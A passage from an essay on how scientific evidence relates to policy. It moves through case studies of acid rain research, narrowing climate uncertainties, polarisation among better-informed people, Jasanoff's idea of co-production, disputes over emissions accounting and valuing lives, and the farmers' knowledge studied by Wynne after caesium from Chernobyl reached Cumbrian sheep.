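Science still played a large part in the ozone case. Benedick thinks that governments could not have reached a deal without the shared body of data that about 150 scientists from several countries had spent more than a year compiling. After 1988 the new evidence led governments to speed up the phase-outs and to extend the controls from 8 chemicals to more than 90. Benedick had an obvious interest in presenting his treaty as bold, but the dates of the findings do not depend on his testimony. They suggest that negotiators needed enough agreement on the facts to take the danger seriously, but much less than proof. The strongest evidence arrived after they already had a policy,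 while they were deciding how far to take it.

### Acid rain

Congress tried something closer to the linear model with acid rain, which forms mainly when sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations turns to acid in the air. In 1980, Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), a ten-year research programme meant to inform legislation. The government was not neutral about the answer. According to the National Academies, the United States and Canada had declared in a joint memorandum that acid rain was "already serious" and that protecting the environment would require reducing pollution.

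The programme's planners had intended to assess the policy choices for Congress in 1985, 1987 and 1989. Pielke and Betsill recount how a new director shifted the emphasis to natural science and how the programme disbanded its assessment group. The first assessment came out two years late, and critics attacked its summary for its emphasis and omissions. The second and third never appeared. A review board later found that less than a tenth of the programme's money had gone into assessment.

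Reason's *No Pap* (1990) put NAPAP's cost at $500 million and said its findings would upset everyone. Industrial pollution had caused most of the acidification of lakes and streams in the eastern United States, which industry had denied. But only 4 per cent of the lakes sampled were acidic, and the researchers found no evidence of the crop damage that some environmentalists had claimed. Pielke and Betsill cite an analysis by Charles Herrick and Dale Jamieson, who thought that NAPAP's many detailed results let advocates pick whichever facts or uncertainties suited them. Sarewitz, who cited Herrick and Jamieson's work, called a similar problem an excess of objectivity.

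By the end of May 1990, both houses of Congress had passed bills to cut sulphur emissions by about half. That October, the House passed the final version by 401 votes to 25 and the Senate by 89 to 10, before NAPAP had published its final assessment. A congressional staffer called the assessment "totally irrelevant" to the law. Pielke and Betsill find that misleading, because the research influenced the debate indirectly and has been useful on other issues.

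Janetos, who managed acid rain research at the EPA, writes in *Lessons Learned From the Acid Deposition Research Experience* that the answer to whether the science mattered is "both yes and no". The programme studied the pollution in order, from chimney to lake, so most of the early money went into atmospheric chemistry. By the mid-1980s, though, scientists already agreed fairly strongly that acid rain had acidified lakes, and there was very little debate about where the sulphur came from. Officials wanted to know how many lakes had been damaged and whether the damage would spread. Ecological field studies could have answered these questions, but they take longer, and the programme had started them late. Very little of the atmospheric detail entered the debate on the law, although Janetos adds that nobody could have set sensible targets without a basic understanding of the atmosphere.

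It remained uncertain whether the cuts were worth the money. In 1984 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) could forecast with reasonable accuracy what each bill would cost and who would pay, but could not evaluate the damage from the pollution or the benefits of reducing it. That had not changed much by 1990. In *Acid Rain*, Kulp, who had been NAPAP's director of research, described the bills before Congress as a "crash effort" costing tens of billions of dollars. Six more years of study had not united even the programme's own scientists behind the policy.

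Political changes explain the timing better. Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, had obstructed acid rain bills as majority leader. In 1989 George Mitchell of Maine, a state downwind of the power stations, replaced him, and the new president, George H. W. Bush, proposed his own bill. It let power companies trade permits to emit sulphur, which promised to make the cuts cheaper. This fits both halves of Sarewitz and Pielke's account, since power had shifted and a more attractive option had appeared.

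The acid rain law is a problem for Pielke and Betsill's argument. They compare the two cases to show that the outcome depends on a good process for linking research to decisions, and they explain convincingly why NAPAP's research went largely unused. But Congress passed a strong law on acid rain anyway, so the failure of the process did not prevent action.

In *The Costs and Benefits of Reducing Acid Rain*, Burtraw, Krupnick and colleagues (1998) later estimated that the benefits of the law would substantially exceed its costs, despite "dramatic uncertainties" in the figures. Most of the benefit they counted came from fewer early deaths, because sulphur pollution also forms fine particles that people breathe in. NAPAP's health research had mostly concerned the possibility that acidic water would leach metals out of pipes. Congress seems to have made a good decision, but the research it had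 paid for hardly covered the best reason for it.

### Two climate uncertainties that shrank

In 2004 Sarewitz used two disputes in climate science as examples of uncertainty that research had not removed. Researchers have since made progress on both, so we can check what happened to the political debate.

One of Sarewitz's examples was climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. A National Academy of Sciences committee estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1979, and the IPCC gave the same range in 2001. Sarewitz noted that Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues had suggested the range had not changed partly because modellers negotiated over it, knowing that a change would have political repercussions. Researchers outside the IPCC process produced wider ranges, including one of 1.0 to 9.3°C, which fitted Sarewitz's view that certainty falls as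 more disciplines and institutions become involved.

The IPCC raised the lower end of its likely range for climate sensitivity to 2°C in 2007 and returned it to 1.5°C in 2013. In 2021 it gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4.0°C, half as wide as the old one, with a best estimate of 3°C. It relied heavily on a 2020 study by Steven Sherwood and 24 colleagues, which combined three kinds of evidence: the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, the warming measured since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. Each is compatible with a wide range of values, but a value that is much too high or too low will usually conflict with at least one of them. Better climate models were not the main reason for the narrower range, since the newest models' estimates varied more than those of the previous generation. In this case, bringing in more disciplines reduced the uncertainty, contrary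 to what Sarewitz expected. Some scientists still disagree, including James Hansen, who argued in a 2023 paper with colleagues for a value near 4.8°C.

The other dispute was over temperatures in the lower atmosphere. Thermometers at the surface showed clear warming from 1979 onwards, but satellites and weather balloons showed much less, and people who doubted global warming often cited the satellite and balloon data. The US government made resolving the discrepancy the first goal in its 2003 plan for climate research. Sarewitz predicted that resolving it "would not really solve anything", because people worry about the consequences of warming, which would remain open to dispute.

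Researchers resolved most of the discrepancy within three years. A satellite's orbit drifts, so it passes over a given place at a slightly different time of day each year, which analysts must correct for. In 2005 Carl Mears and Frank Wentz showed that John Christy and Roy Spencer, who produced the best-known satellite record, had applied this correction in the wrong direction. Christy and Spencer accepted this, and their warming trend rose from about 0.09 to 0.12°C per decade. Other researchers found that sunlight heating the balloons' sensors had distorted the trend they recorded. In 2006 a federal report, with Christy among its lead authors, concluded that the global discrepancy no longer existed. Some disagreement remained about the tropics, where most models still predict more warming high in the atmosphere than the instruments show.

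In both cases the research brought specialists closer to agreement on the facts, as its funders had hoped. But American Democrats and Republicans moved further apart. In 1997 roughly half of each party told the polling company Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, two years after the federal report, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with only about two-fifths of Republicans. Satellite data also remained part of the political argument. In December 2015 Senator Ted Cruz opened a hearing by saying that satellites had shown no significant warming for 18 years.

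The IPCC published its narrower range in August 2021. A year later Congress passed the largest package of climate spending in American history with no Republican votes, and in July 2025 it repealed much of that package with no Democratic votes. Both times the government acted without agreement on policy. Delegates from the IPCC's member governments, who approve the summary of each report line by line, accepted in 2021 that human influence on the climate is unequivocal, but they continued to disagree about who should cut emissions and who should pay.

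Sarewitz's prediction about the satellites therefore holds up well, but the history does not support his stronger claim that research makes disputes worse. The parties were moving apart for many other reasons, and nobody can say how far apart they would be if the satellite error had gone unnoticed.

### Do better-informed people agree more?

Surveys and experiments can separate the effect of knowledge from some of these other influences. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012), Dan Kahan and colleagues tested the idea that people disagree about climate change because many of them understand too little science. They asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change. They also measured the respondents' scientific knowledge, their skill with numbers, and whether they leaned towards hierarchy and individualism or towards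 equality and community.

People who scored higher on science literacy and numeracy were very slightly less worried about climate change (correlations of −0.05 and −0.09), although they should have been more worried if ignorance were the problem. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarians and less among individualists, so the gap between the two cultural groups was widest among the people who scored best. Kahan's explanation is that one person's opinion has no effect on the climate but can lose that person friends, so people use their abilities to defend what their group believes.

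Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff examined beliefs on six topics in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs on controversial science topics* (2017). They used the 2006 and 2010 rounds of the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, which had about 4,500 and 2,000 respondents, though not everyone answered every question. On stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, political or religious divisions were larger among people with more education or more knowledge of science. On nanotechnology and genetically modified food, they found little sign of such divisions at any level of knowledge. Greater knowledge therefore seems to go with polarisation only on topics that have already become tied to political or religious identity.

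Both studies compare people at a single point in time, and the associations are modest. They show that scientific knowledge does not remove disagreement, but researchers would need an experiment to show that giving someone new evidence pushes that person further from an opponent.

Bojana Većkalov and collaborators ran an online experiment with 10,527 people, reported in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). They told some participants that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The message improved people's estimates of how far scientists agree by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 68th percentile of the group that did not see it. It had a much smaller effect on people's own beliefs about climate change, from 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, and on worry,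 about 0.05. The researchers found no direct effect on support for public action. A second version, which added that most scientists consider climate change a crisis, worked no better.

The message did not polarise people either. It had a larger effect on those who leaned right or had little trust in climate scientists, mainly because more of them had underestimated the consensus. This is evidence against the more pessimistic reading of Kahan's results. The participants were volunteers and not representative of their countries. They also received only one short message, so the experiment may understate what years of consistent reporting could do. The effect shrank at each step from knowing what scientists think, to agreeing with them, to wanting the government to act.

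### Which science do politicians use?

Unlike most voters, politicians have staff and expert witnesses, yet the two parties cite largely different research. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2024), in *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (published in *Science* in 2025), traced the papers cited in congressional committee documents and by 121 American think tanks. Only about 5 per cent of the papers were cited by both sides. Democrats also cited science nearly twice as often as Republicans in committees and five times as often in think tanks, as Ruiz-Branch reported in *Policy decisions affected by party affiliation, views about science*. The think tanks matter because governments at every level rely on them more than on any other source for science-based policy knowledge, according to *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026).

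A follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), produced a similar figure. Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science* reports that it covered about 425,000 citations to nearly 200,000 papers, and that both parties had cited 6.7 per cent of the papers.

These percentages sound worse than they are. The average paper in the follow-up had only about two citations, and a paper cited only once cannot be cited by both parties. Two committees run by the same party might also cite few of the same papers. The parties can also cite different papers and still agree about the facts, since two studies can report the same result. The figures do show that the parties rarely start from a common set of sources, although the linear model assumes they do.

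The overlap between the parties' sources also varies by subject. In Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan-cited science is rarely used by policymakers*, Furnas says the parties share few sources on race, gender or climate, but more on economics. They often cite the same economists on taxes but still favor different tax policies.

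## What does it mean that science and social order are co-produced?

Sheila Jasanoff, who teaches STS at Harvard, argued in *States of Knowledge* (2004) that people make their knowledge of nature and the institutions of their society together, and that neither alone explains the other. She calls this co-production. Her account begins with how something like "the climate" becomes an object that scientists can measure and governments can take charge of, whereas counts of which papers politicians cite start from research that already exists.

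The fine particles that the EPA regulated in 1997 are a simple example. People inhaled them long before anyone set a limit, but someone had to define "fine" as up to 2.5 micrometres across. Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, lists fine particulate matter among the terms that regulators' advisers must define before anyone can set a standard, a task that is both technical and political. The new standard then required monitors for particles of that size. Epidemiologists used the monitoring data in studies that informed later revisions of the standard.

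Jasanoff rejects the linear model, in which influence runs from science to policy. She also rejects the reverse account, in which some critics explain scientific findings by the interests of whoever paid for them. She dislikes the phrase "social construction" because it suggests that society comes first and constructs science. One study she takes as an example to follow is the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer's 1985 work on Robert Boyle's air-pump experiments in seventeenth-century England. Few people could watch the pump at work, so to establish what happened inside it, Boyle also had to establish whose testimony gentlemen should trust.

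### Four pathways

Jasanoff names four ways in which co-production usually happens: people make identities, institutions, discourses and representations. Her contributors supply an environmental example of each.

The example of identity is the European Environment Agency, which supplies the European Union with information. Claire Waterton and Brian Wynne argue that the agency had to assume that a European public existed to justify its reports, and that the reports helped to create one. Its staff were choosing between two ideas of Europe. One was a centralised Europe in which officials used uniform data to harmonise policy. In the other, the agency would draw attention to what nobody knew so that citizens in different places could intervene. Wynne had sat on the agency's management board, so he knew it well but was not a detached observer.

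William Storey describes co-production in an institution, the Imperial Department of Agriculture for the West Indies. Britain founded it in 1898, when its sugar colonies were in ecological and economic trouble. Officials regarded some of the colonies' social problems as natural ones that science could remedy. This gave the empire a reason to intervene and gave agricultural scientists a secure place in its government. Other governments copied the department.

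Charis Thompson's chapter on the African elephant shows how a discourse can change. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, had listed the elephant as a single endangered species and banned the ivory trade. Wildlife managers in southern Africa thought they had too many elephants for the land, while most other African governments still feared poachers. In 1997 the treaty's members moved some southern populations to a less strict list, with new monitoring. Thompson argues that this depended on African governments agreeing that people could both hunt and protect elephants, not on a new finding about elephant biology. This explanation is only partly convincing, because southern herds were in fact larger, though counting elephants could not determine whether the treaty should protect a species or a local population.

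The last pathway, representation, includes the maps, models and statistics people use to picture nature. The book's chapter on climate science gives an environmental example.

### Two meanings of one word

Many researchers and funding agencies now use "co-production" in a different sense, for research that scientists carry out with the people who will use it. In Future Earth's interview *To be inclusive, you need more voices* (2014), Jasanoff called this weak co-production and, jokingly, "Miramax co-production", after film credits. Each participant contributes a skill or viewpoint, and the product is better for it. In her strong version, people who describe the world are also describing how they want it to be, and this happens "like it or not".

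The difference between the popular sense of co-production and Jasanoff's matters in work on adapting to climate change. *Climate change and STS* (Beck, Forsyth and Mahony, 2024) discusses a well-known image of women in northern Bangladesh growing vegetables on floating gardens of water hyacinth during floods. A project that consults these women is co-production in the popular sense. Studying co-production in Jasanoff's sense also means asking who decided that the "community" was the right unit to consult, and why the problem was defined as flooding rather than, say, the women's lack of other ways to earn a living. Critics have argued that such projects can reinforce gendered roles and ignore what the state ought to do.

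### How the climate became global

Clark Miller, who wrote the chapter on climate in Jasanoff's book, points out that for most of the twentieth century climate meant average weather. Meteorologists worked out the climate of a place by averaging years of readings taken there. In 1966 the US National Academy of Sciences reported estimates that carbon dioxide might change temperatures by a few degrees. It observed that past changes of this size had been catastrophic in some places but had not stopped the advance of civilisation. The IPCC's later estimates were of similar size, but it saw one global risk where the academy had seen many local problems. As late as 1983, in another report, the academy compared changes in rainfall and sea level to the other stresses that nations and individuals adapt to.

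By then, computer models represented the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation as a single system, which could be at risk as a whole. Governments created the IPCC in 1988, and four years later they signed a convention to prevent dangerous interference with "the climate system". At first they were unsure whether the IPCC's work was science or diplomacy. The United States sent more than twenty people to its first meeting, led by someone from the State Department. Germany sent one academic, who had to ask the German embassy in Geneva for a diplomat.

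The global average temperature is one of two kinds of number that helped make the climate a matter for world government. Nobody experiences this average. Analysts calculate it by taking each weather station's departure from its own long-term average, then averaging the departures over a grid that covers the earth. A limit on this average, such as 2°C, applies to everyone, so no country can set or keep it alone.

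The other example is the national emissions account. Under the UN climate convention, each government is asked to report the greenhouse gases released on its territory, which makes states responsible for those emissions. Other accounting methods assign responsibility differently. In 2014 the researcher Richard Heede traced 63 per cent of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions since the eighteenth century to 90 producers of fossil fuels and cement. Consumption-based accounts assign some of China's emissions to the foreign buyers of its goods.

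The global view also had a basis in physics. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from Delhi has the same effect as a tonne from Detroit. In 1896, long before any international body wanted the answer, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated its effect on temperatures around the world. Miller could reply that he is explaining why governments adopted the global view in the late 1980s, not who thought of it first.

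### Whose emissions count?

In 1990 the World Resources Institute (WRI), a research group in Washington, ranked countries by their contribution to global warming. Brazil, China and India came third, fourth and fifth. *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (Agarwal and Narain, 1991), a reply from the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, called the ranking "environmental colonialism".

Agarwal and Narain objected mainly to how WRI had divided the natural absorption of carbon dioxide among countries. On WRI's figures, human activity released 31,100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, of which oceans and vegetation absorbed 17,500 million and 13,600 million stayed in the air. WRI credited each country with absorption in proportion to its emissions, so the largest polluters received the largest credit. Agarwal and Narain instead divided the absorption equally among the world's people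 and blamed a country only for what it emitted beyond its share. The table shows the effect in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The approximate figures are calculated from the totals and percentages in their pamphlet.

| | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world population | 16.2% | 4.7% |
| Emissions | about 1,070 | about 4,480 |
| Absorption credited by WRI | 604 | 2,519 |
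| Remainder under WRI's rule | about 470 | about 1,960 |
| Absorption credited under equal shares | about 2,840 | about 830 |
| Remainder under equal shares | none | about 3,650 |

Agarwal and Narain then let high emitters use the leftover shares of countries like India, which reduced the American remainder. When they added the other greenhouse gases, China and India dropped out of the top 15, although the emissions data were the same. But Brazil rose to second place, and Laos and Côte d'Ivoire joined the list, so the rule did not favour every poor country.

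Agarwal and Narain also objected to treating methane from a subsistence farmer's rice field like carbon dioxide from a large car, and wanted to separate "survival emissions" from "luxury emissions". The philosopher Henry Shue later developed the idea in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions*, and his wording is now the usual one. Jasanoff called Agarwal and Narain "naive co-productionists" because they had attached a moral adjective to a physical quantity. She meant this largely as praise, since she thought they had seen that the history of a carbon dioxide molecule matters when governments start to regulate or trade it.

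Part of the dispute was factual. WRI had assumed that Brazil was losing 8 million hectares of Amazon forest a year, an estimate for 1987, when landowners were hurrying to clear forest before a tax credit ended. Agarwal and Narain cited ten-year averages of 1.7 and 2.3 million hectares. Better satellite surveys can correct that mistake, but they can't show how much of the carbon dioxide absorbed by the ocean belongs to an Indian or an American.

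### The price of a life

A similar dispute broke out in 1995, while the IPCC was preparing its second assessment. Economists drafting a chapter on the damage from climate change had to put a value on the deaths it would cause. They used a standard method, which starts from what people will pay to reduce a small risk. If 10,000 people face a danger that will kill one of them, and each would pay $150 to remove it, together they would pay $1.5 million to prevent one death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. People with much lower incomes might pay only $15 each, which gives $150,000. The draft used roughly these values for rich countries and the poorest ones, so ten deaths in one of the poorest countries counted about as much as one in a rich country.

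India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, rejected the method in a letter to other governments. The Global Commons Institute, a small campaign group in London, argued that it understated the damage and so weakened the case for cutting emissions. The economists, led by David Pearce, stood by their figures and said they were reporting what people would pay, not ranking anyone's worth. The summary that governments approved later that year said there was no consensus on how to value lives or add them up across countries.

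Both sides had a point. Economists can measure what people will pay, and a poor country deciding whether to buy flood defences or vaccines may need to know it. But adding these amounts into one global figure treats a dollar lost by a poor family as no worse than a dollar lost by a rich one. Pearce and two of his co-authors later showed that giving more weight to the losses of poor people can remove the difference between the values. Unweighted sums also treat the world as a collection of consumers with different budgets, while equal values treat it as a single community whose members have equal claims.

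### How nations test what they are told

People in different countries also expect different things of official experts. In *Civic Epistemologies*, Jasanoff uses the title phrase for the ways a nation's public expects the state to produce, test and use knowledge. She introduced the term in *Designs on Nature* (2005), which compared biotechnology politics in the United States, Britain and Germany.

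Jasanoff called the American style contentious. Americans tend to distrust officials, so opponents test a claim by attacking it in court or in Congress, and agencies defend themselves with numbers, which seem to leave less room for personal judgement. The EPA's fine-particle rules, which relied on a Harvard study of six cities, provoked this kind of test. In 1998 Congress passed a law meant to force researchers to release data from publicly funded work. She reports that its sponsor, Senator Richard Shelby, added it to a spending bill at the last minute, mainly to obtain the Harvard data.

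By her account, people in Britain place more trust in individuals with experience and a record of public service, and in evidence that any sensible person could observe. Germans look to committees that bring together the recognised institutions and viewpoints to reason towards a common position. In the 1980s, for example, the German parliament had a commission of politicians and outside experts examine genetic engineering, though the Greens dissented from its report. When the right parties are represented on a committee, there is less demand for others to observe its work.

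The comparison helps explain why the same finding can reassure people in one country and not in another. It also gives reason to doubt that a single format for expert advice would work everywhere. But descriptions of national styles can become stereotypes, and the styles change. Britain, for example, set up a food agency committed to greater openness after ministers had wrongly assured the public that beef from cattle with "mad cow disease" was safe. A shared American style may explain why Democrats and Republicans fight about the climate in hearings and lawsuits, but it cannot explain why their beliefs about it differ.

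### Technologies of humility

Jasanoff's 2003 essay is her most practical answer to the linear model. She thinks governments rely too heavily on "technologies of hubris", her term for predictive methods such as risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and climate modelling. These methods mainly cover dangers that people already know how to calculate. They discourage debate by presenting judgements as objective results, and they are hard to adjust when their assumptions are challenged. Toxicologists, for instance, usually test one chemical at a time, although everyone is exposed to many at once.

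She proposed adding "technologies of humility", which are habits and procedures for dealing with what nobody can predict. They centre on four questions:

1. Framing: what is the purpose? A body that regulates single chemicals will never learn what mixtures do, however good its tests are.
2. Vulnerability: who will be hurt? Risk assessors sort people by age, sex or biology, but history, place and social ties also matter. Two elderly people with the same heart condition face different risks in a heatwave if only one has neighbours who call round.
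3. Distribution: who benefits? In the late 1990s campaigners forced the company Monsanto to abandon a technique for making crops produce sterile seed, which would have stopped farmers from replanting part of their harvest. No official body had asked how the gains and losses would fall.
4. Learning: how can we know? After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the chemical industry improved its accounting and its communication about risks. But it developed no method for judging the danger of moving a technology into a very different industrial culture.

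Jasanoff wanted citizens to help answer these questions from an early stage of research. She thought public meetings were not enough. Participants may lack time or specialist knowledge, and opening up the data can give each side more to attack, as Sarewitz would expect. She nevertheless claimed that participation organised around her four questions promised richer deliberation without hardening people's positions. She gave no evidence for this claim, which resembles the one made for the linear model, with better discussion in place of better facts. She admitted at the end that the four concepts were untested and might prove too weak to change institutions.

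The questions are still useful as a checklist. An official who had asked the third one about WRI's ranking would have noticed who gained from its rule for sharing out absorption. But the checklist gives no guidance on what to do when the answers conflict, for example when a dam would protect one valley and flood another, or on when to stop asking and decide.

### Could the thesis be wrong?

Jasanoff presents co-production as an idiom, a way of interpreting events, rather than as a theory that makes firm predictions, so it is hard to test. She says that it "begs for illustration rather than proof". Her contributors mostly chose cases in which knowledge and institutions had changed together. Anyone who looks for a social change to go with each scientific one will probably find one.

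Some of the claims are specific enough to check, though. Jasanoff says some scholars in this tradition think stubborn social problems are seldom solved without changes in knowledge. The American acid rain law of 1990 looks like a counterexample, since it followed a change of political leaders when scientists had already agreed on the main cause for years. A defender could correctly answer that the law created a new object, the tradable permit to emit a ton of sulphur dioxide, and made power companies install instruments to measure their emissions continuously, but most of this new knowledge came after the vote.

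The temperature record is evidence that institutions do not also shape what scientists find once they have chosen a quantity to measure, because groups with different backers have produced results that agree. Government scientists in several countries have long reported similar warming. In 2011 Richard Muller, a physicist who had doubted their methods, produced an independent estimate that closely matched theirs, partly funded by a foundation linked to the oil billionaire Charles Koch. Jasanoff can reply that she rejects social determinism, and that co-production concerns which quantities people measure and what authority the results acquire. That reply is fair, but it is compatible with much of what the linear model claims about science.

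A defender of the fact-value distinction might also say that the thesis adds little. WRI and Pearce's economists made value judgements inside their calculations, much as the Red Book committee had warned that risk assessors do, and the remedy is to state those judgements openly. This remedy addresses most of what went wrong in both disputes, but it helps less with the categories themselves. An analyst could declare every assumption in a national emissions account and still leave readers thinking that only states can be to blame. Co-production is most useful here, because it prompts people to ask what a different account would show and who would then have to act.

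Jasanoff presents the thesis mainly as description, and concedes that it explains how an arrangement came about better than it forecasts the effects of a decision. She also hopes the description will change behaviour, since people who see that an arrangement was once a choice may reconsider it. The practical advice for policymakers is fairly modest. They should find out which rules produced an important number and publish the results under the main alternatives. An environment minister who saw both emissions rankings would know that the order depends on how one shares out the oceans and forests. Co-production would not give her the argument about fairness she would still need to choose between the rankings, though Agarwal and Narain offered one.

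## What did Cumbrian sheep farmers know that government scientists did not?

Jasanoff wanted citizens to help assess technologies, but she said less about what they might know that experts do not. The best-known case comes from Cumbria, in north-west England, where radioactive rain fell on the hills after the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, drew on long interviews with hill farmers whose sheep the government had banned from sale. He argued that the farmers had relevant expertise and that government scientists ignored it.

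### Three weeks that became 26 years

The Chernobyl cloud reached Britain on 2 May 1986, and thunderstorms over the following days washed radioactive caesium onto the uplands. On 6 May the environment secretary, Kenneth Baker, told Parliament that none of the cloud's effects presented a risk to health (Hansard, 1986).

A week later, the Ministry of Agriculture found 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram in lamb from the Cumbrian fells (open hills), above the limit of 1,000. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) includes this result in a history of the restrictions. The agriculture minister, Michael Jopling, later explained in Hansard that he had not acted in May because such young lambs would not go to market until the autumn. In June, tests showed that some contaminated lambs were already on their way to market. On 20 June he banned the movement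 and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales for 21 days, and said in Hansard that he expected caesium levels to fall before the lambs were sold. On 24 July the government made the ban indefinite.

The first restrictions, including those in Scotland and Northern Ireland, covered about 9,800 farms and more than 4 million sheep, a fifth of the UK's flock. From August farmers could sell sheep under a scheme called Mark and Release. An inspector held a radiation monitor against each animal and painted those that failed. Farmers could move the painted sheep to cleaner land, but nobody could slaughter them until they had lost enough caesium.

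The number of restricted farms in England had fallen from 1,670 to 150 by October 1987 (Hansard, 1987), then hardly changed for several years. The figures in the table come from Nisbet, ministers' answers in Hansard (1989, 1993), and grough's *Chernobyl lamb ban still in force 21 years on* (2007).

| | Restricted farms in England | Sheep on them |
|---|---|---|
| June 1986 | 1,670 | 867,000 |
| November 1989 | 150 | about 170,000 |
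| May 1993 | 126 | about 110,500 |
| May 2007 | 9 | 11,500 |

The Food Standards Agency lifted the last controls on 1 June 2012, when eight farms in Cumbria and 327 in north Wales were still under restriction, without waiting for every sheep to pass the test. Wearne (2012), in *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls*, told the agency's board that the limit had never been the point at which lamb became unsafe. Field (2011), in *An Assessment of Radiocaesium Activity Concentrations in Sheep in Restricted Areas*, calculated that someone who ate a lot of lamb, all of it at the limit, would receive 0.26 millisieverts a year, compared with a legal limit of 1 millisievert for public exposure from sources such as nuclear plants. Baker's assurance about health was therefore easier to defend than Jopling's timetable.

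### Why the forecast failed

The scientists who expected the ban to last three weeks reasoned roughly like this:

1. Rain leaves caesium on the grass, and sheep eat it.
2. Lambs excrete caesium quickly. Once they stop eating more of it, the concentration in their meat halves about every 12 days.
3. Rain washes the remaining caesium into the soil, which locks it away, so the new grass grows clean.

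On these assumptions, a lamb at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram would fall below the limit in a week, and one at about 3,300 would take three weeks.

The third step holds for the lowland clay soils that scientists had researched. Clay minerals consist of thin layers that open slightly at the edges, and caesium lodges there. According to *The Dynamics of Radio-Cesium in Soils and Mechanism of Cesium Uptake*, this binding is almost irreversible. But the fells are mostly acid peat, which is rich in organic matter and leaves caesium in a form that roots can absorb. The grass took the caesium up again, and lambs that had already excreted some ate more. Wynne found that scientists had studied upland peat before, but they had looked at erosion and at how deep substances sink, not at whether caesium stays chemically mobile.

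The farmers did not know how caesium would behave in peat either, and Wynne does not report that any of them predicted it. Some ecologists told him that they had known and had warned the government, but that the physical scientists who dominated its advisory system ignored them. Wynne thought the question of who had known what was extremely complicated and left it for further research. If the ecologists were right, the ministry could have corrected its forecast by listening to a wider range of scientists.

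### Grass, fences and markets

The farmers' knowledge became important when officials tried to manage the contamination. The ministry advised them to keep their lambs a little longer on the cleaner valley pastures. This advice was radiologically sound. *Chernobyl radiocaesium in an upland sheep farm ecosystem* (Howard and Beresford, 1989) found that caesium in sheep on a west Cumbrian farm declined when the flock came down onto enclosed land.

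A hill farm has very little valley grass. Farmers normally use it to fatten lambs for about three weeks and then sell them. If they kept a whole year's lambs there, one farmer said, the pasture would be "reduced to a desert in days", and the damage would carry over into the next breeding season. They usually sell in batches, because each sale leaves more grass for the remaining lambs. Another farmer complained that ministry staff could not grasp this. One official expected contamination levels to fall once the sheep were eating imported feed, such as straw. This amazed farmers who had never known a sheep to eat straw.

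The advice was also expensive to follow. Some farmers who waited missed the period in which they had to sell to qualify for compensation. Those who sold got very low prices for painted sheep, which many lowland farmers bought, kept until the caesium had gone and resold at a good profit.

The clearest example of the farmers' expertise is an experiment with bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. Researchers spread different amounts on plots of fellside and planned to compare the sheep grazing there with sheep on untreated ground. They fenced the sheep in to keep them on the right plots. The farmers objected that their sheep were used to roaming open fell and would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The researchers went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

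This is better evidence than the complaints about straw, because the farmers correctly predicted how an experiment would turn out. However, Wynne gives no measurements from the trial, so readers have to rely on his account of why it ended.

### Was it really from Chernobyl?

The farmers were less consistently right about the source of the caesium. The area that stayed under restriction formed a crescent close to Sellafield, a nuclear reprocessing plant on the Cumbrian coast, formerly called Windscale. In 1957 a reactor there had caught fire and spread radioactive iodine and caesium over much the same hills. Farmers nearby had to pour away their milk for weeks, and the authorities kept much about the fire secret for decades. Many farmers now suspected that the contamination came from Sellafield, and some thought the government had been waiting for an accident elsewhere to blame.

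The scientists had a good test for whether the contamination came from Chernobyl or Sellafield, because both sites had released caesium-134 and caesium-137. Caesium-134 has a half-life of about two years and caesium-137 of about thirty, so the proportion of caesium-137 rises as the material ages. Chernobyl fallout contained about twice as much caesium-137 as caesium-134, while in Sellafield's older material the ratio was about ten to one. On the day he announced the ban, Jopling told Parliament that the ratio in the lambs was characteristic of Chernobyl and not of anything to do with Sellafield.

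Wynne reports that officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. So the farmers who thought some of it had been there before were right, though others were wrong to say that none had come from Russia. The admission does not establish how much came from Sellafield. One farmer had noticed that the worst spots lay where steam from the cooling towers hit the fells. Wynne thought a connection not unreasonable, because low cloud can deposit radioactive material directly on hillsides, but that does not show that the steam contained any.

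Wynne was more interested in how the farmers reasoned. When he asked why they doubted the isotope test, many talked about the fire of 1957. He first thought they had not answered the question, then realised they were explaining why they did not believe the people reporting the test. The farmers had also asked the ministry for measurements taken on the fell tops before Chernobyl. It sent them figures from after the accident, and then older ones from the coast. They concluded that the ministry either had no such data or was hiding them. Secrecy about the 1957 fire is a fair reason to trust the same institutions less about where the caesium came from in 1986, though it can't show where it did come from.

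### The deficit model

In 1985 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a report on the public understanding of science. Wynne thought much of the interest in the subject came from scientists and officials who worried that people could not, or would not, understand correct messages about risk. Critics call this view the deficit model, which holds that people reject expert advice because they lack knowledge, and that the remedy is to give them more of it. It follows naturally from the linear model, since anyone who believes that facts produce agreement has to explain why some people hear the facts and still disagree.

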